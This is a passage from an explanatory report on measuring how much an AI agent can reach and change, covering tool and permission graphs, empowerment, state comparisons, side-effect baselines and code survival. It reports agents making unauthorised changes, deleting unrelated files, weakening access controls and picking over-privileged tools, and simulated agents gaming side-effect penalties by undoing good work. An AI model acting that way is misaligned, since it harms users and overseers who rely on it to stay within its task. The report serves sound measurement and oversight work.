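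Now suppose the shop adds a shell with network access, running under an account that can read and write the files and send mail. The agent can use the shell to do anything the account can do, so it can change all three resources in every row of the table, as well as many websites. Removing the file-reading tool doesn't change what the agent can reach, because the shell can read the same files. The graph therefore loses most of its ability to distinguish one set of tools from another.

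The graph can still be informative if its permissions belong to accounts and resources. If the shop stops the account from reading the file with the login, neither the file-reading tool nor the shell can open it. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access-control system for agents and argues for defining permissions over resources instead of tool calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* derives an agent's reach from its credentials, file permissions, network routes and delegated access, and notes that a warning in the prompt removes none of these. It discusses a database incident in which a single identity could delete both the live data and the backup.

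### From a count to bits

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach m resources and has time to act on all of them. If it can change each resource in exactly one way or leave it alone, independently of the others, there are 2ᵐ possible outcomes. Its empowerment is then m bits, or one bit per resource.

Most resources have more than two possible conditions. If resource i has kᵢ, empowerment is

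$$\log_2 \prod_{i=1}^{m} k_i = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 k_i.$$

Counting resources treats each one as a single bit. A database with a thousand independent yes-or-no entries can store 1,000 bits, but it adds only as much to the count as a lamp that is either on or off.

This crude count has the advantage of ranking agent Y above agent X. Y reaches ten services with 10 bits, while X reaches only one resource with its 8,192-bit scratch file. Putting Y first is more sensible if nobody ever opens the file.

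Counting tools is less reliable than counting resources. Y might have a separate tool for each service or one tool that takes the service's name as an argument, so its score could be ten or one depending on how a programmer packaged the same abilities. What a call does also depends on its arguments. The mail tool can write to one colleague or to every customer, and the database tool can correct a spelling mistake or empty a table. An analyst could split each tool into several nodes, but would then have to choose how finely to split it, which is the partition problem again.

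The reachable set also includes tools that only read. Reading a customer's record can raise serious privacy concerns, but it doesn't change the record, so it adds nothing to state-space empowerment unless the agent later acts on what it read.

### How researchers build tool graphs

Researchers first used tool graphs to help agents plan. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, including ControlLLM, which searches a graph of tools and resources for a sequence of calls that completes a task.

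*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph to find cases where an agent passes on more private data than its user intended. A program first compares each function's output type with every other function's input type. It keeps a pair if the types match, if one contains the other, or if the output can be converted. This leaves many pairs that make no sense together, such as reading an email and then using its text to read an unrelated file. A language model therefore reads the functions' descriptions and removes pairs where the first function's output isn't a sensible input for the second.

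Lin and colleagues call the result an over-approximation, meaning it should contain every valid combination, though any one run will use only a few. They tested the method on four agents they had built, whose graphs had 107 nodes in total. It found 312 edges, 301 of them correct, and missed another 20. They don't explain alongside these figures how they decided which edges were correct.

A true over-approximation would have missed no valid edges. If each valid edge independently has a 6% chance of being absent, about 17% of three-edge chains will be incomplete. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use the graph to formally verify that no data can pass from a sensitive source to a public destination. Because the graph is missing edges, the lack of a path is useful evidence that data can't pass, but it doesn't prove it.

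*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of tools to generate training tasks. When a model explored tools chosen at random, successive calls were unrelated, and nearly all the resulting tasks needed only one lookup. To build the graph, a language model then judged whether one tool's output could serve as another's input, possibly after some transformation. For 993 tools, this gave about 83,000 edges and an average of 88 successors per tool.

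If each of those successors also has 88 successors, and so on, a typical tool has 88³, or about 680,000, possible continuations of three calls. These continuations can involve at most 993 different tools. If the edges were scattered at random, two further calls would be enough to reach more than 99.9% of them. Real tools form clusters, so reaching that many may take more calls, but in a graph this dense the reachable set is likely to be almost the same from any starting tool.

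The evidence for individual edges is limited. The language model rated its confidence in each edge as high, medium or low, with about 64,000 edges rated medium or high. Keeping only those would leave roughly 310,000 three-call continuations if the loss were spread evenly. People audited 100 of the generated tasks, but not the edges. A model explored the graph in 9,749 runs with real tool calls, which shows that many chains work. However, Lu and colleagues report no error rate for the edges.

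They also kept only tools that store nothing between calls and need no login, so most of the 680,000 continuations must be sequences of lookups. One of the generated tasks is to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. An agent with only these tools would have a huge number of possible continuations but could change almost nothing outside its transcript.

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a much sparser graph from a larger collection of tools. Three language models voted on whether one tool depended on another, and a fourth broke ties. Tools with at least one dependency had 4.47 successors on average, which gives about 89 possible sequences for the next three calls.

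| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Share of possible edges | Basis for the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRaft, four separate agents | 107 | 312 | 11% | Type matching, then a language model |
| Firefly | 993 | About 83,000 | 8% | A language model, with confidence ratings |
| ParaAgent | 50,011 | 147,503 | 0.006% | A vote of language models |

Part of the difference comes from the tools, since a larger and more varied collection contains more unrelated pairs. But the studies also define edges differently. A tool that returns a city's name can supply input to a weather tool, which would count as an edge in Firefly even though the weather tool works without it. Yue and colleagues separate strong dependencies from conditional ones, and only 43,087 of their edges are strong. Comparing the number of continuations for two agents therefore makes sense only if the same method produced both graphs.

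A graph based only on data passing between tools can also leave out important actions. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of a tool that deletes all of a user's notes. The tool takes no input and returns no output, so matching inputs to outputs doesn't connect it to anything. *EnvFactory* has a language model add the missing links. Starting from permissions also avoids the problem, because the permission to delete notes leads directly to the tool.

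Tool descriptions may be incomplete. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) supplements them by running each tool in a sandbox and recording which files it opens and which network connections it makes.

### Harmless and serious effects

Analysts can compute reachability quickly and before deployment. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the source code of 5,399 open-source agent programs without running them, in a median time of about 14 seconds each. The median program graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges, and covered prompts, models and memory as well as tools. In 238 programs, the analysis found paths by which text in a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool.

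Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73 as real risks. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but its effect was harmless or limited. Thirteen of these paths only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five used a restricted calculator that the analysis had mistaken for a tool that runs arbitrary code. So 98 of the 100 paths were valid, and nearly all the false alarms came from misjudging a path's effect.

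The method also missed some risks. Of 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools, the researchers found that it should have flagged nine. The causes included tools that programs attach while running and custom code that the analysis didn't recognise.

### Weighting by permission level

An analyst can separate trivial effects from serious ones by giving each resource a weight and adding up the weights in the reachable set. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels tools by whether their effects are local, external or physical, whether they write or execute, and whether their impact is moderate or high. These labels could serve as a basis for the weights. Leaving a Slack channel is labelled moderate impact, and withdrawing money from a cryptocurrency exchange is labelled high. Running a terminal command is also labelled high, but its effects are labelled local,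 which would be misleading for a terminal with network access.

Different weights can reverse a comparison. In the shop example, the agent can change two resources if it can't read files and two if it can't send mail. Suppose the shop gives the files a weight of 0.1, other people's inboxes 0.3 and the database 0.6. The agent then scores 0.4 if it can't read files and 0.7 if it can't send mail. A shop that worries more about what its customers receive might swap the last two weights, which would also swap the scores.

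If one agent's reachable set contains everything in another's, its total is at least as high whatever the weights, as long as none are negative. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for agents that delegate work. It gives each resource a weight from 0 to 1 for its potential damage and each agent a budget. An agent can reach only resources that are within its scope and whose weight fits within its remaining budget. A sub-agent never receives more scope or budget than the agent above it, so its reachable set lies inside that agent's set. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can reach only the resources in the sub-agent's set.

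The reachable set can still include more than an agent could use in one run. For example, if an agent has 0.5 of its budget left and ten resources are weighted 0.1 each, all ten are in its reachable set, but it can use only five.

### Weighting by tested success

Reachability doesn't depend on skill. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini would have the same reachable set on the shop administration site, although only GPT-4o ever logged in. An analyst could account for skill by weighting each path by how often the agent completes it. Liu and colleagues describe a planning system, ToolNet, that updates the weights on its edges from past use.

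Multiplying the success rates of individual edges can give the wrong success rate for a chain, because failures often have a common cause, such as the agent misunderstanding the task. Testing whole chains is more reliable. Lin and colleagues tested 3,035 prompts, each written to lead a GPT-5.1 agent through a particular chain, and 2,845 (94%) produced the intended calls. The rest failed because the agent misunderstood its instructions or lacked data or identifiers that the chain needed.

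These prompts described the steps, so the 94% measures how often an agent can follow a chain when told to. How often it would choose that chain on its own is a separate rate, which depends on the tasks people set and on the agent's habits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents often choose a tool with more privileges than the job needs, so an agent may use its most powerful tools even for modest tasks.

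Weighting by success makes the measure more like effective empowerment, while the unweighted set is closer to potential empowerment. Someone worried about an attacker should keep the unweighted set as well, because a weight of zero may only mean that the agent hasn't succeeded yet. For example, twenty failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

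### Agents in use

The largest survey of agents' tools covers which tools are available, but not what they can reach in combination. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Tools for acting, as opposed to reading or reasoning, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of the downloads. Downloads count installations, not calls, but they suggest that many agents have general-purpose tools, which make a tool graph uninformative.

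Stein also rates the stakes of each tool, using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. A tool gets the rating of the occupation whose tasks it supports. This is practical for such a large collection, but two tools that support the same occupation could do very different amounts of damage.

Measuring the combined reach of a deployed agent requires access to its accounts and settings. Lin and colleagues built their own agents because they couldn't inspect the inner workings of commercial ones, and Wang and colleagues excluded finished products such as Claude Code. Even an agent's owner may struggle to list its starting permissions, because they come from many separate systems.

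The list also changes, because an agent can write a script and so create a tool that no earlier graph contains. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) warn in *Agentao* that plugins, skills and sub-agents can give an agent more possible actions than its user expected. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may need frequent re-validation where tools change during a run. *FAVA* (2026) adds facts to its permission graph as the agent works and checks authorisation again before any action that has an effect. This makes the graph more accurate, but the updated version isn't available before deployment.

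A graph of accounts and resources needs fewer updates, because a new script has only the permissions of the account that runs it. The graph becomes outdated when the agent gains a new login or someone grants it more access. For example, the shop's agent could email the database administrator and ask for access. If the analyst adds an edge for every request a person might grant, almost everything becomes reachable, but without those edges the graph leaves out one of the most ordinary ways to gain access.

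## Measuring changes that outlast the agent's run

A permission graph lists what an agent could change, but an analyst can also look at what it did change by checking what is still different after the run ends. The differences may be in files, code, database records, public posts or scheduled jobs. Some remain even after the sandbox is reset, such as the material that AISI had to work with GitHub to remove.

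A list of artifacts differs from empowerment because it covers only the sequence of actions the agent took, whereas empowerment compares the outcomes of many possible actions. An agent that posts the same notice every morning has zero effective empowerment but leaves 365 posts a year. The list is still a useful proxy for an operator who wants to know how much of an agent's work will affect other people next month.

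To measure lasting changes, the analyst records the state before and after the run and excludes any changes that would have happened without the agent. The analyst then tracks how long each remaining change lasts and what later depends on it.

### Comparing the state before and after

Several benchmarks already compare states in this way. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, a file-storage service and a project tracker. It saves the database tables before and after each run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified. Any change the task doesn't call for counts as a failure, except in fields such as the time of the last update. Every run starts from an identical copy that nobody else can alter, so all the differences come from the agent.

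*E-Bench* (2026) also grades its 323 tasks by differences between database states. *ClawsBench* (2026) checks emails, calendar events, documents and files, and deducts points for unsafe changes. One reason to grade the final state is that different sequences of tool calls can achieve the same goal (*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, 2026).

An agent's influence also includes changes that nobody asked for. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models worked on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents changed something without authorisation in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where any change before asking for clarification broke the rules. On the other tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for more serious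 cases, in which a coding agent completes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls.

These comparisons show that a change happened, but not how much it mattered. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether an unauthorised change reached anyone outside the workspace, which happened in 7.6% of runs, but doesn't rate the consequences. The comparisons also cover only the records that someone chose to save, which is the partition problem again. Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications because the agent can't see them. This is reasonable for grading tasks, but a notification may be the only way a calendar change affects anyone.

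### What would have changed anyway

On a live system, other people and programs also change things during the run, so the analyst needs a baseline state to compare the result with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines for training agents to avoid unnecessary damage. The agents lost reward for any deviation from the baseline, so a badly chosen one could lead them to learn unwanted behavior.

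The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it counts changes made by anyone else as the agent's. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Some agents trained with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have counted as an irreversible change.

Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline no longer counts the eaten sushi against the agent, but it can reward an agent for undoing its good work. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline and letting it break brought the world closer to that state.

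The stepwise baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then counts once, when the agent takes it, so the agent no longer gains by putting the vase back. But comparing the current state directly with this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at that step, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating how both the actual state and the baseline would develop if the agent did nothing more.

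The table shows these baselines applied to a shop's database and files. The numbers are counts of the items that differ, excluding the list of scheduled jobs, on the assumption that the analyst waits until all scheduled changes have happened. The stepwise columns are the sum of the differences from every step.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise, direct comparison | Stepwise, with later effects |
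|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague adds 40 orders and the agent does nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent creates a file and then deletes it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent cancels the automatic deletion of a record | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent schedules a price change for Monday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start gives the most sensible measure of lasting change in every row. The fault that Krakovna and colleagues found in this baseline concerns how agents behave when the measure affects their reward, so it matters to a developer who rewards agents for making few lasting changes but not to an analyst who only observes them.

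On a live system, an analyst can't observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A sandbox lets the analyst run that case too, but on a live system the analyst has to estimate it and decide what counts as doing nothing. If a shop's agent stopped answering customers for a day, 200 emails would go unanswered. If the shop had never installed the agent, an employee might have answered them all. The agent is responsible for 200 replies under the first comparison, but it may be responsible only for their wording under the second.

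Stepwise inaction has a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Measuring the size of a difference

Counting records treats the loss of a rough draft like the loss of a company's only customer list. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which future states the agent can no longer reach. For the current state s_t and the baseline s′_t, relative reachability is

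$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where R(x; s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all states.

Suppose an agent can turn ten settings on or off, which gives 1,024 possible states. If it permanently locks one setting, it can no longer reach half of them, and the measure is 0.5. Locking two settings gives 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent locks one setting in a new position. It therefore can't distinguish locking one setting from locking several.

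Krakovna and colleagues also considered measuring side effects by how much the agent's empowerment falls, but they point out that this would miss some side effects. If the agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place, it may be able to reach exactly as many states as before, though different ones. Relative reachability counts the lost states without offsetting them with new ones, so an agent also gets no credit for building something useful.

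Relative reachability also needs a list of states, and there is no such list for a language-model agent. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that calculating it exactly is infeasible beyond small grids. They suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback.

### How long changes survive

The best evidence on how long changes last comes from software, because programmers keep a history of every change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether agents' code lasts as long as human code, so Rahman and colleagues analysed the same lines in 88 ways.

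For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, the result depended on whether Rahman and colleagues treated every line of code as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But one edit often changes many lines at once. After they allowed for this, only three comparisons showed that Devin's code changed sooner, no more than chance would produce, and one showed that it lasted longer. Comparisons within the same projects showed no difference, although they could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

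The results were steadier for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Copilot's lines were about a third less likely to change at any given moment than human lines in the same projects. This could mean that the code was good, or that it was in parts of the program nobody needed to touch. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that a file's recent history is a better guide to when it will next change than who wrote it, so how long an agent's code survives depends heavily on where the agent puts it.

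Changing a line doesn't necessarily mean it had failed. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about one in four changes fixed a defect, for agents and people alike. Short-lived code can also be valuable. *Agentic Much?* (2026) suggests that agents make it easy to write several prototypes before choosing a design. Comparing them might determine how the product works for years, even if the rejected ones last only an hour.

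### A thousand files and one setting

A simple index combines survival with later use:

$$\text{index} = \sum_i w_i\, d_i\, u_i.$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of artifact i, dᵢ is the number of days it survives and uᵢ is its average number of uses per day. Measuring uses per day avoids counting survival twice, because total uses already grow with time. The index is then the weighted number of later uses.

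Suppose one agent writes 1,000 files that nobody opens, and another changes one setting that 200 programs each read once a day. All the changes last 90 days. A backup program copies every file each night, so the analyst has to decide whether copying a file counts as using it.

| How the analyst counts | Agent that writes 1,000 files | Agent that changes one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of artifacts | 1,000 | 1 |
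| Index with equal weights, backups count as uses | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Index with ten times the weight for the setting, backups count as uses | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Index with equal weights, backups don't count | 0 | 18,000 |

If backups count, the agents tie when the setting has five times the weight of a file, and a small change in the weights around that point can reverse the ranking. The analyst can't determine the right weights from the database. Excluding backups gives those uses a weight of zero, which seems sensible here, but a rule that excluded all automatic uses would also exclude the 200 programs that read the setting.

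The index also does not count an important artifact that nobody has needed yet, such as a page of emergency instructions. To measure a deletion, the analyst would have to estimate how often people would have used the deleted file.

Even a correct count of uses doesn't measure how much a changed setting affects the programs that read it. If the agent changes a time limit from 30 to 31 seconds, all 200 programs will read the new value but may behave exactly as before. Measuring the effect would require running the programs with the old value as well and comparing the results.

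### Why counts can overstate reach

Companies often count artifacts because they are easy to count. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The estimated factor was about 1.46 relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The larger figure uses the starting state as its baseline, while the smaller one uses a baseline closer to what would have happened without AI.

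The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but little evidence of how much anyone used the new code, because developers are unlikely to undo a harmless feature that nobody notices. People were also looking less closely. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues state that their checks don't show the value of the added code.

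Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, they estimated how much each kind of output grew after developers adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

| What the researchers counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
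| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code would suggest that AI had multiplied these developers' influence by 17, while counting releases would suggest an increase of 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks, since people still had to review the code and prepare it for release. They also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

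Counts overstate reach when most artifacts go unused, and understate it when a few are used very heavily. For example, a one-line change to a popular software library counts as one commit, however many companies install it.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Empowerment researchers have also studied agents that leave lasting changes. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), simulated agents could dig up, carry and place blocks in a small world modelled on Minecraft. At each turn, an agent sampled 1,000 sequences of 15 actions from each state it could move to next. It then chose the state whose sequences led to the most locations.

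An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. When lava divided the world, the climbing agent built a bridge across it, and when lava spread over the ground, it sometimes stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The choice of baseline affects how the dam is valued, because the agent has moved a few blocks relative to the starting state but has saved part of the world from the lava relative to doing nothing.

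Salge and colleagues propose separating an agent's artifacts from its own movements by replacing the agent with a new one. If the old agent had walked to a better part of a maze, the new one gains nothing from the walk, but a new climbing agent can immediately use a staircase the old one built. They also estimated how much empowerment each finished world would give to agents with other bodies. The climbing agent's world gave less empowerment to the flying agent and to one that could not climb.

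This test suggests that an artifact's weight in the index could be the number of bits it adds to a later user's empowerment. If a staircase raised the number of places a climber could reach from 9 to 36, it would add 2 bits to that climber's empowerment and perhaps none to that of an agent that can't use stairs. To calculate these weights, the analyst would need a list of later users and a channel for each. Both are available in the block world, but for a file on the internet they are as hard to specify as the empowerment of the agent that wrote it.

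### What a list of artifacts leaves out

The agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. It left the world almost unchanged, yet its estimated empowerment included all the places it could have reached by digging. A list of artifacts leaves out options the agent had but didn't use. If an agent has permission to delete a company's records but hasn't deleted them, its list is the same as that of an agent without permission.

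Some effects also leave no trace in the records that the analyst compares. Suppose an agent cancels a meeting by mistake and restores it five minutes later. The calendar ends up as it began, but some invitees may already have made other plans. An agent can also change someone's mind in conversation or read a confidential file without altering any of these records.

Many artifacts have more than one author. Rahman and colleagues identify the agent from the information attached to each pull request, and found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code. Demirer and colleagues don't report how autonomous agents affect releases, partly because the agents' work goes into the developers' own projects, where its contribution is hard to isolate.

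Comparing with inaction doesn't settle who deserves credit for a change. If an agent writes a correction to a program and a reviewer accepts it, each gets credit for the whole change, because the program would have stayed the same if either had done nothing. If two agents submit the same correction and the reviewer accepts whichever arrives first, neither agent gets any credit, because the reviewer would have accepted the other's.
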